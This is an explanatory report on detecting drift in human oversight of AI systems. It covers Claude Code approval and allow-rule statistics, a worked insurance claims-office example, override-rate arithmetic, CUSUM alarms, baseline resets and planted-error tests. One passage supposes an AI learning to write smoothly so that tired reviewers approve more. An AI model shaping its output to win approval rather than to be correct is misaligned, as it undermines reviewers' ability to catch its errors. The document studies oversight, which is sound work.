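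On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly replaced SR 11-7, their earlier guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is expected to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Leung's *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (2026) describes the new guidance as a set of principles that is explicitly non-enforceable. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on which the regulators plan a separate request for information. It therefore doesn't require banks to log how their employees override an AI agent.

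### Habitual clicks and saved rules

Some of the largest published figures on how people approve an AI's actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

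An approval rate of 97% does not by itself prove that people aren't checking what they approve. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. In January, the claims office's reviewers opened every file and caught 160 errors, and they would still have accepted 98.4% of recommendations if they made no mistaken overrides. The rejected plans are better evidence, since they suggest that users push back when something seems worth thinking about. But a user may reject a sound plan because they wanted a different feature, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people catch mistakes. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, in which an AI model screens the commands instead of the user. However, its experiment, in which paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands, also supports the suspicion that people approve requests without checking them.

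Many users had gone further and told the agent to stop asking for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule by hand for Bash, the program through which the agent runs commands on the computer. An allow-rule approves a type of command in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost any command. Both figures appear to be shares of all active users. If so, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

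Habitually approving commands without reading them can have the same effect on safety as saving a rule that approves them automatically, but the two leave very different evidence. Suppose a developer approves 3,000 commands between January and June, gradually stops reading them, and in July approves one that deletes a customer database. None of the 3,000 dated approvals in the log shows when the developer stopped reading. Now suppose a colleague gets tired of the requests on 4 May and saves a rule that allows any Python command. In July the agent deletes a database with a Python script, without requesting approval. The colleague decided on 4 May to stop checking a whole class of actions, and must have known it, because the purpose of the rule was to stop the requests.

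The saved rule passes the date and control tests for a decision point. It also passes the connection test, because the deletion used the kind of command that the rule allowed. It is less clear whether the rule passes the notice test. The colleague knew that checking would end for Python commands, but may not have realized that a Python script can delete files, send data elsewhere or do almost anything else. A warning about this when the user saves the rule would remove the doubt and make the developer's later excuse much weaker.

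Users can also switch off permission requests in quicker ways than setting a rule. About 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for Bash commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. A click on "don't ask again" can be dated and has lasting effects, but the user may have made it as automatically as the approvals before it.

An organization can find out when such a choice was made only if it recorded the date. A settings file contains the rule but does not necessarily record who added it or when, so the organization should log each change separately. It should also log when the rule is in force, because auto mode suspends very broad rules without deleting them, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A developer who leaves auto mode in October may reactivate a rule from May that they have forgotten.

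The growing share of users with broad rules is a form of drift through settings, but in a company somebody could be responsible for the overall share. Claude Code lets administrators set a default mode for the whole organization, so a security manager who learns that half of the developers have broad rules knows about the drift and can respond to it. The claims office can treat its batch setting the same way by recording who switched it on, why, and when it will switch off automatically unless someone renews it.

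### Signals of real review

Most acceptances in the claims office are single clicks, so the office needs other signals to tell whether reviewers looked at the file. Dissanayake and colleagues compared several signals in their experiment with 36 people and a coding agent. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt successfully with a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Their confidence differed little, so a manager would have learned very little by asking whether they were sure. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 out of 5 on the successful tasks and 4.12 on the others. In the second, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

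The true difference in review time is probably less than the extra five minutes recorded, because the clock kept running while people repaired a defect they had found. The claims office would have the same problem if reviewers had to fill in a form to override a recommendation. It should stop the clock when the reviewer reaches a decision, or compare only the times for acceptances.

Participants also paused more on the successful tasks, spending 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% on the others. Presumably they were reading or thinking. Their typing speed and cursor movement did not differ. Some workplace software counts time without typing as idle, and an office that subtracted this time from review time would lose part of its best evidence. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish good review from bad, so there is little reason to make claims reviewers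 wear sensors.

Finding a defect depended more on what people checked than on whether they checked at all. In one task, the agent's code for keeping a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Across the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic test in 65. In 23 tasks the checks were only generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 they tested something specific to the task, in 35 they produced evidence that could expose the defect, and in 30 they recognized it. They fixed 28 defects. A log that counted extra checks would therefore show review in 92% of the tasks, although participants fixed only 39% of the defects.

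After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The share of tasks with extra checking stayed at about 92%, so a count of checks would not have shown the improvement either. For the claims office, recording whether a reviewer opened the doctor's notes on a claim that depends on them is therefore more useful than recording how many documents the reviewer opened.

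Attention also seemed to rise and fall quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one sound task in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests a monthly average could hide short bursts of careful review after each known mistake.

The experiment also gives a reason to compare reviewers with their own past rather than with each other. When participants rated themselves as more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer and run more checks. But people who rated themselves highly throughout were not reliably more thorough than people who gave themselves low ratings. Review times should probably also be compared with the reviewer's own past, since some people read faster than others. If reviewer 14 took nine minutes per claim in January and takes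 two now, that is more worrying than a colleague who has always taken six.

### What to monitor, and the cost of monitoring

Mitchell and colleagues assembled an inventory of ways to support human oversight, including extra steps that make people think, limits on which actions need approval, training, work schedules and the design of jobs. One category, behavioral monitoring, consists largely of patterns to look for in logs:

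- **Time:** reviewers take less time while approving as much as before, or take no longer when the work gets more complex.
- **Overrides:** reviewers disagree with the system less often as time passes or as the work gets more complex.
- **Evidence-seeking:** reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

In the claims office, review time would give the clearest early warning. Each reviewer handles about 500 claims a month, and the time spent on them falls from 83 hours in January to under 17 in December. Over the same period, each reviewer's correct overrides fall from about eight a month to four, a drop that could be due to chance in any one month. But the override rate would also fall if the AI had improved, and review can get faster for good reasons, such as a better screen layout.

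Comparing review time with the complexity of the claim helps to rule out some of those reasons. Suppose that in January a reviewer takes four minutes on a claim for a dental check-up and 20 on one for cancer treatment, and by December both take 95 seconds. A better layout might shorten both reviews, but it would be strange if it made them equal. The same comparison can be made for how often reviewers open the evidence. Never opening the doctor's notes may be a sensible use of time on £200 claims, but not on £200,000 claims.

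The log should keep the AI's wording as well as its recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. They worry about a feedback loop in which a developer uses people's approvals as training data. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to write smoothly, and reviewers will then approve even more. An insurer could unintentionally start such a loop by sending its acceptance log to the AI's supplier as proof of good recommendations.

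All of these measures become less reliable once people have a reason to influence them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the manager sets a minimum of five minutes per claim, a reviewer can open a file, answer some email and accept the recommendation five minutes later. This brings the average review time back up without making patients any safer. Combining several signals makes the measures harder to game, because the reviewer would also have to open the right documents and give a sensible reason. The office can also avoid rewarding or punishing anyone for review time. If it uses short times only to choose claims for a second reviewer to examine, reviewers gain little by prolonging their reviews.

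Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data for other purposes, such as performance evaluation. The objection is serious in the claims office, where a minute-by-minute record of which page each of 20 people had open would show who works slowly after lunch as well as who has stopped reading. Reviewers who expect the data to affect their pay will also start changing how they work to look better in the log. Article 26 of the EU rules requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk AI system at work, but it doesn't limit what an employer may do with records of how people review the system's output.

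Removing names from the log would protect reviewers but make it impossible to trace responsibility. A reasonable compromise is to keep the names and restrict who can see them. Managers would receive monthly figures for the team, each reviewer could see their own, and an investigator could open individual records after a serious error. The log would also record who looked up whose data, which would discourage managers from browsing individual records.

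### What 1.2 seconds can prove

The dispute over Cigna shows what an investigator can learn from timing records. ProPublica took its figure of 1.2 seconds per denial from internal company documents. Over the two months, that amounts to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna disputes the figure, but if it is right, the doctors could not have read those patients' files individually, because nobody can read a medical file in a second.

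The 1.2-second average could reflect batch approvals rather than a brief look at each case. ProPublica described doctors signing off denials in batches, and a doctor who spends a minute approving 50 at once averages 1.2 seconds per case. If the log recorded batches separately, an investigator could tell batch approvals from brief individual reviews. An investigator can use a very short review time to show that no real review took place. A long review time is weaker evidence that one did, since a file can stay open for ten minutes on an unattended screen, so the investigator would need other evidence.

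Members of Cigna's health plans sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argued that they had been promised a medical director's judgement on whether their treatment was necessary. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. A court takes the allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling did not settle how the doctors had worked. The members sued the company and not the doctors whose names were on the denials. That fits their complaint, because the doctors were using a process that other people had designed.

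The claims office's log would mislead an investigator about who was responsible for the decline. It lists reviewer 14 beside the cancer denial but omits the manager and the director, who decided how many claims each reviewer handles and how closely anyone watched the results. The investigator would most easily find the person with the least power over the decline, which is how operators end up in a moral crumple zone. The office can correct this by logging what managers do in the same detail, including who raised the daily workload, who extended batch acceptance and who received the monthly figures. If the director opens the September report at 9:10 on the 3rd and closes it at 9:11 without a comment, the log should record that as well as the reviewer's 95 seconds.

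## Telling drift from improvement and dating its start

With such a log, the claims office can plot its override rate every month. The rate can fall because the AI has improved or because reviewers are checking less carefully, so the manager needs other evidence to tell which has happened. If checking has weakened, an investigator will later want to know when that began and when somebody in charge heard about it.

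### What an override rate is made of

Reviewers override wrong recommendations that they catch, and also some correct ones that they reject by mistake. The override rate is the sum of the two:

override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Here e is the AI's error rate, d is the detection rate, and f is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers override. Until now the office's AI has been wrong on 2% of claims, but the arithmetic is easier to see with a less accurate system. If the AI is wrong on 10% of claims, and reviewers catch 60% of its errors and override 2% of its correct recommendations, the override rate is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.078, or 7.8%.

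Some months later the rate is 4.32%. A better AI or worse reviewers could produce exactly this figure:

| | AI error rate (e) | Detection rate (d) | Needless overrides (f) | Override rate | Missed errors per 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 60% | 2% | 7.80% | 400 |
| AI improves | 4% | 60% | 2% | 4.32% | 160 |
| Reviewers get worse | 10% | 25.2% | 2% | 4.32% | 748 |
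| AI and reviewers both get worse | 20% | 31% | 2% | 7.80% | 1,380 |

Missed errors fall by more than half in one case and almost double in the other. The last row is even worse because the override rate stays the same while the AI makes twice as many errors and reviewers catch about half the share they used to. A manager looking at that rate would conclude that nothing had changed.

The override rate may also fall harmlessly because reviewers make fewer needless overrides as they get to know the system. In this example, eliminating needless overrides would lower the rate only to 6%, so a fall to 4.32% must be at least partly due to a change in the AI's error rate or the detection rate. Needless overrides make up a larger share of all overrides when the AI's errors are rare. If the AI is wrong on 2% of claims and reviewers catch 80% of its errors but reject 2% of its correct advice, more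 than half of all overrides are needless.

The log supplies only one number for an equation with three unknowns, so the office has to measure something else to solve it. For example, it could plant known errors to find d, or have someone review a sample of claims again without seeing the earlier answers to estimate e. Until it does, the manager has only circumstantial evidence. Gaube and colleagues propose having senior clinicians and safety teams interpret clusters of overrides alongside processing times, incident reports and software changes. They would first separate random variation from a real trend, then consider causes such as model drift, a misleading interface, workload or poor training. They would meet on a schedule and again after any system update.

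In the claims office, comparing override rates across reviewers would help distinguish drift from improvement. If all 20 rates drop in the week that a new version of the AI arrives, the AI has probably improved. If they drop at different times over several months, and drop most among the people whose reviews have become shortest, the cause is more likely the reviewers. This evidence can mislead, because telling reviewers that the new version is better also gives them a reason to relax.

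### Decay or a change of method

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports figures that could reflect either drift or improvement in oversight. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

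This could be decay, with people tiring of approval requests, switching them off, and then noticing only problems that are obvious while the agent is running. The programmer Simon Willison writes that "confirmation fatigue is real". More interruptions also don't necessarily mean that people catch more errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

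Anthropic favors the explanation that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible and would explain why auto-approval and interruptions rise together, but it doesn't require anyone to have become more alert. Suppose that people at every level of experience interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in other sessions. Increasing the share of auto-approved sessions from 20% to 40% would then be enough to raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns. The 21% and 1% rates are invented, and the calculation ignores differences in session length, but it shows that the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of greater vigilance.

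There are other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each action. The figures on auto-approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and only heavy users could reach 750 sessions by early 2026, so part of the difference may come from comparing different kinds of people. The AI may also have improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That looks like a falling e, although Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

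Telling decay from a change of method would require the share of harmful actions users caught under each way of working, which the study does not include. Anthropic concludes that what matters is whether people are in a position to step in, and that rules should not require them to approve every action. It also warns that the change may be slower or different in fields where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it. Claims review is closer to those fields than to programming, because nobody can test a denial by running it, as they can with code.

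### When disengaged people override more

Disengaged people tend to do whatever takes least effort, which can lower or raise the override rate. In the claims office, a reviewer who has stopped paying attention accepts everything, so the rate falls. In a hospital, inattention can raise it, because when prescribing software interrupts a doctor with a warning about a drug interaction, the quickest way back to work is to override the warning. An organization therefore has to work out which response takes least effort before it decides whether a falling or rising override rate is a concern.

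Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One was overload, meaning too many uninformative alerts to sort through. The other was desensitization, meaning a declining response to the same alert over time, which more closely resembles oversight drift. They used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013, with over 1.2 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts.

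They found evidence of overload. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. They found no evidence of desensitization over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination in older patients, who were increasingly likely to have been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

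Six reminders are not many, and clinicians who typically received more than 4,000 a year may already have been desensitized when the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a 2012 experiment by Embi and Leonard in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. More recent work again focuses on volume. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study of British nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. A claims office whose override rate changes should therefore check what else changed, such as the number of claims or the share of trivial ones, before attributing the change to time.

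Two other problems with the hospital data also apply to the office. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so acceptance could hardly fall further. Similarly, if the office's override rate is already near zero, it can barely fall, however little the reviewers read. Ancker and colleagues also could not check which overrides were justified. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and not wanting to update the resuscitation status at that moment. A log would record that as an override, though the reminder had simply come at the wrong time.

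### How a cumulative-sum chart works

The office wants to notice a fall soon, whatever its cause. The simplest method is to compare each day's or month's rate with a limit, but this ignores earlier periods. A run of slightly low months may never cross the limit, even though together they are strong evidence of a fall. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, avoids this problem by adding up evidence case by case, as *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains.

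The office first chooses two rates to compare: the normal override rate, 7.8%, and a rate it wants to detect, 4.32%. Each claim then adds to or subtracts from a running total according to which rate makes the outcome more likely. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give the weights for yes-or-no outcomes, which are natural logarithms of the ratio of the two probabilities:

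- An acceptance has a probability of 95.68% at the lower rate and 92.2% at the normal one, so it adds ln(0.9568/0.922) = 0.037.
- An override has a probability of 4.32% at the lower rate and 7.8% at the normal one, so it adds ln(0.0432/0.078) = −0.591.

The total starts at zero. After 40 acceptances in a row it is 1.48, and an override then brings it down to 0.89. If a subtraction would take it below zero, the software sets it to zero. Without this floor, a long period of careful checking could push the total far below zero, which would delay the alarm if checking later declined. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 5.

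While the true override rate is 7.8%, the total falls by an average of about 1.2 per 100 claims, so it keeps returning to the floor. If the rate suddenly drops to 4.32%, the total rises by an average of about 1.0 per 100 claims. It then takes about 500 claims to reach the threshold (5 ÷ 0.0099, the threshold divided by the average gain per claim). The whole office handles that many in one working day, but a single reviewer, at 24 claims a day, needs about 20 working days.

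The total can also reach 5 by chance when nothing has changed. With these settings, that happens about once in 15,000 claims, or every six weeks for the whole office. A manager who investigates several false alarms will soon stop investigating. As Xie and colleagues explain, a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. With a threshold of 10, the office would wait two days for an alarm instead of one, which is easily acceptable, and false alarms would be more than 15 years apart. One reviewer's chart would need about two months to raise an alarm at that threshold, so the office might keep the lower threshold for individual reviewers and accept an occasional unnecessary conversation.

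The office should chart both its overall rate and each reviewer's rate. If one reviewer in 20 drops from 7.8% to 4.32%, the overall rate moves by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is probably too little to trigger an alarm on the overall chart. But charts for individuals often have too little data. Hubig and colleagues simulated hospitals whose results had truly worsened, and for small ones, with about seven relevant patients a year, most charts raised no alarm within the year. A reviewer who handles only a few claims of a particular kind would be just as hard to monitor.

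### Gradual decline takes longer and is harder to date

The delay of 500 claims assumes that the override rate drops overnight. Suppose instead that it falls evenly from 7.8% in January to 4.32% in December because reviewers gradually catch fewer errors. The chart's total rises on average only when the rate is below 5.9%, because above that rate overrides lower the total more than acceptances raise it. The rate doesn't reach 5.9% until July, so for the first six months each day's claims still tend to push the total back towards zero, even though checking is getting worse. By July the detection rate has fallen from 60% to 41%, and reviewers miss 590 errors a month instead of 400. A chance run of acceptances may set off the alarm earlier, particularly with a low threshold, but the office cannot count on that.

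After an alarm, the last time the chart's total was at zero is an estimate of when the change began. This works reasonably well if the rate dropped suddenly. If the rate declined gradually, the estimate depends partly on which lower rate the office chose when it set up the chart. In this example, the decline began in January. Ignoring chance variation, the chart set for 4.32% dates the start to July. With the same claims, a chart set for a smaller fall, to 6.5%, would date it to early March, because its total would start rising once the rate was below about 7.1%.

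Assareh and Mengersen (2012), in *Change Point Estimation in Monitoring Survival Time*, measured how far off such estimates can be even when the change is sudden. They simulated heart surgery patients, changed the average survival time after the 500th patient, and recorded the chart's own estimate of where the change occurred. The average estimate ranged from patient 417 to patient 2,561, depending on the size of the change. Estimates tended to be too early for large changes and far too late for small ones.

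They also tried a Bayesian method, which calculates how probable each possible starting point is. It was usually closer to the true date, and it gives a range as well as a single date. In one simulated decline, it gave an 80% probability that the change fell between patients 359 and 709. The range is more honest to report than the single date, but it can also be wrong, and in another of their examples the true date lay outside it. *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (Browne, 2022) replaces the sudden jump with a change that starts, continues for a while and stops. This suits oversight drift better, but the user has to specify in advance which speeds of change are plausible, and a claims office that has never measured drift would have to guess.

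An investigator should therefore be careful with a claim such as "checking began to deteriorate on 4 July", because the date may depend on the chart's settings as much as on the reviewers.

### Onset, alarm, notice and response

Four different dates can end up in the file after an alarm, and it is easy to confuse them. The claims office's might look like this:

| Date | Claims office | What happened | Can it be a decision point? |
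|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated onset | Between March and July | Reviewers had probably begun to check less | No, since nobody decided anything |
| Alarm | 21 August | The running total crossed the threshold | No, since nobody knew yet |
| Notice | 3 September | The director received a report | Yes |
| Response | 17 September | The director ordered a change, or the deadline for doing so passed | Yes |

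Investigators can use the estimated onset to decide where to look for causes and which old claims to check again, but it can't show that anyone was at fault on that day. The alarm shows what the office could have known, but an alarm that goes off at night informs nobody until someone sees it. An analyst who sees it the next morning and says nothing for two weeks has received notice and may be responsible for the delay. The analyst's lapse is separate from the director's and has its own date.

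Notice must also let the director tell drift from improvement. A message that the CUSUM has reached 5 means little to most directors, and Hubig and colleagues acknowledge that the chart's values are not directly interpretable. Even a director who is told that "the override rate has fallen from 7.8% to 5.6%" could still believe that the AI has improved. The alarm should start a short investigation to measure the detection rate, the figure given in the 3 September report.

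English hospitals have worked with a similar sequence since 2007. Imperial College London runs cumulative-sum charts on deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. When a chart crosses its threshold, the college informs the national regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), and may write to the hospital trust's chief executive. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, an early alert was critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, where a public inquiry later examined severe failings in care.

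Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, measured how long each step took after an alarm. The letter to the chief executive went out a median of 15 weeks after the alarm. Analysts at the regulator, the CQC, wrote their report a median of six weeks after the letter, and the CQC's investigation typically ended 23 weeks after the letter. A chief executive who had done nothing ten weeks after an alarm would usually not have heard about it yet, but by week 30 the letter would usually have been on file for months.

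Of 154 alerts that the CQC pursued, trusts found care that they could improve in 69%, and in 25% they thought that failings might have affected patients. But Cecil and colleagues examined 204 alerts and, for 62% of them, found no information on why the CQC had decided to pursue or close the case. The CQC was also less likely to pursue an alert if the trust had already had one for the same condition within a year. It pursued 44% of these repeat alerts, compared with 79% of the others. There may have been good reasons, since some repeats overlapped with open cases, but without a recorded reason, an outsider can't tell a sensible decision from a regulator getting used to alarms. The claims office should require a sentence of explanation whenever someone closes an alarm, including when they conclude that nothing is wrong.

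### Moving the baseline

An office can miss drift if the baseline it uses for comparison shifts too. Suppose the manager compares each month's override rate with the month before. In the gradual decline, the rate falls by about 0.3 percentage points a month. With 10,000 claims a month, chance alone moves the difference by about as much, so no comparison looks alarming. But December's rate is 3.5 points lower than the rate in January of the same year, a fall about ten times what chance would explain.

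Current data can be compared with a moving reference, which covers the recent past and advances with the data, or with a fixed one, which stays at a period before any drift. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper about detecting changes in online shopping data, uses both. A moving reference adapts to seasons and new products without anyone's attention, but it adapts to careless reviewers just as readily. Browne describes the same danger in methods that keep re-estimating what is normal. Data from the start of a slow change alter the baseline, which makes the rest of the change harder to see.

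Disease surveillance partly solves this problem by leaving a gap between the baseline and the day being checked. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes a system that compares each day with a 50-day baseline ending ten days earlier, and filters suspected outbreaks out of that baseline. The gap stops the first days of an outbreak from making the next ones look normal. It would do little for the claims office, where drift lasts most of a year and all the data in a 50-day baseline would already reflect some of it. The office needs to keep January's rate as a fixed reference, even if it also uses a moving baseline to catch sudden changes.

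If a new version of the AI makes fewer errors, the override rate should fall, and a chart that still uses 7.8% as its reference will raise alarms until someone updates that figure. People often do this right after an alarm. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs*, a 2026 paper on patient survival, mentions that monitoring often restarts after a signal with a new model of what is normal. Changing the model is a much bigger step than resetting the running total to zero. If the office resets the total in August but keeps 7.8% as normal, and checking is still poor, the chart will probably raise another alarm within a couple of weeks.

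Suppose instead that the analyst who gets the alarm in August remembers that a new version arrived in May, assumes that it explains the fall, and makes the current rate of 5.6% the new baseline. The chart is now set to detect a fall of the same proportion, to 3.1%, and its total will rise on average only when the rate is below about 4.2%. The rate is still 4.32% in December, so on average the total never starts to rise, even though reviewers go from catching 38% of errors to catching 25%. Resetting the baseline looked like routine maintenance, but it switched off the warning for the rest of the year.

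Someone with authority over how the office checks claims should therefore have to sign any change to the baseline, on a form that records the date, the old and new rates, and the reason. The form should also include the current detection rate and how the office measured it. A director who signs without a detection rate has accepted a lower override rate without finding out whether the AI improved or the reviewers checked less well. If the detection rate is listed as 38%, the director has accepted a decline in checking, and the form records who accepted it and when.

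## Planting known errors to measure vigilance

A director who approves a new baseline needs a current detection rate, which the override log can't supply. The office can estimate one by planting errors, which are known mistakes it creates and puts among real cases to test whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors in a month, they are catching roughly 60% of errors of that kind.

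The idea is older than AI. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that American regulators require clinical laboratories to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, and it proposes the same kind of test for employees of AI companies who review what AI agents do. The companies have begun to plant failures to test their automated monitors, but none has published a comparable test of the people behind them. In Britain, the data protection regulator's guidance, ICO's *Human review*, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to make sure that human review of AI is meaningful.

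### Building and inserting a planted error

Suppose the claims office gives each reviewer five planted errors a month, or 100 among its 10,000 claims. It could work like this:

1. A senior reviewer copies a claim that the office settled long ago, changes the patient's details, and attaches a wrong recommendation in the AI's usual style.
2. Another senior reviewer checks that the recommendation really is wrong and that the file contains the evidence against it.
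3. The software puts the claim in a reviewer's queue at a random time, looking like any other.
4. The software logs the decision as usual and labels the entry as a plant in a field that reviewers can't see.
5. Once the reviewer has decided, the software cancels the decision so that no letter or payment goes out. It then shows the reviewer the planted error, whether or not they caught it.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes two sources for the wrong recommendation. The office can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce errors the AI would never make. It can also reuse real AI mistakes that people corrected in the past. These look natural, but because people caught all of them, they are probably easier to spot than the mistakes that got through. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two.

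The second reviewer's check can follow the method in *Tampered ML* (2026), which planted flaws in the designs of machine-learning experiments to test AI models and asked human reviewers to validate the flaws. Each reviewer saw the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one before learning what the flaw was. The reviewer then judged whether the flaw was fair and consequential. If a senior claims reviewer can't tell which of two recommendations is right, the planted error is a poor test of anyone else.

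The office should also plant omissions, for example by removing the specialist's letter from a file, because they may be much harder to notice than false statements. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information. People may not share this weakness, but planting only false statements would not show whether they do.

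The hidden label also lets the organization exclude planted errors from its other statistics. If reviewers override 7.8% of real recommendations and catch 60 of 100 planted errors, counting the planted errors would raise the apparent override rate to 8.3%, and any change in the number planted would look like a change in how reviewers behave.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have the longest public record of planting errors at work. Screeners check X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which they almost never find. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of such an item into the image of a real passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing the technique. Officials hoped that showing screeners fictional threats throughout a shift and recording every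 response would make them more diligent.

A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was fictional. If it wasn't, someone searches the bag. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fictional item, so that the test doesn't replace the real inspection. The system records each projected item as a hit or a miss, and the screener's score is the share of hits.

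These scores can show attention declining within a single shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, described a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more projected items after ten minutes. Their hit rate dropped by 2% at first and then fell faster as the shift went on.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether the scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats. It analyzed almost 1.2 million projected items shown to 728 screeners over four years at a European airport, which aimed to project an item into 2.9% of bags. It compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people hired for the purpose tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50%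 higher odds of passing a covert test. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another. The European sample is much larger, though it covers only one airport.

Screeners caught a larger share of projected items than of real ones, which they found in 79% of covert tests. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of projected items should not be expected to catch 90% of actual threats. The same caution applies to a claims office. A fall from 60% to 25% in the share of planted errors caught, at the same difficulty, is good evidence that checking has weakened, but reviewers who catch 60% of planted errors may well catch less than 60% of real ones.

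The airport's average score rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the pictures, since the airport had about 1,000 in each of its two libraries and had to replace only some of them each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. If familiarity was the cause, an airport's scores could improve while its screeners became no better at finding weapons, or even slightly worse.

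### How much five plants a month can reveal

In the override example with the less accurate AI, the detection rate fell from 60% to 25.2%. Suppose the claims office manager flags any reviewer who catches one or none of five planted errors in a month. A sound reviewer, who catches 60% of errors, has a 1.0% chance of catching none (0.4⁵) and a 7.7% chance of catching exactly one (5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴), so the rule flags them in 8.7% of months. With 20 sound reviewers, that makes about 1.7 false alarms a month. A reviewer whose detection rate has dropped to 25.2% is flagged in 63% of months, so the manager misses more than a third of the real cases each month.

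Collecting more results before judging anyone solves most of this:

| Results counted | Flag at or below | Chance of a flag at 60% | Chance of a flag at 25.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one month, 5 plants | 1 caught | 8.7% | 63% |
| One reviewer, six months, 30 plants | 12 caught | 2% | 98% |
| Whole office, one month, 100 plants | 45 caught | 0.2% | Almost certain |

The office-wide figure is good enough to act on after one month. If checking weakened evenly over the year, the total would probably drop to 45 or below by June, when reviewers would be catching about 44% of errors. But if one reviewer fell from 60% to 25.2% while the other 19 stayed careful, the total would drop by less than two catches, too few to notice. To detect that, the manager needs the reviewer's six-month figure, and by then the reviewer has handled about 3,000 claims.

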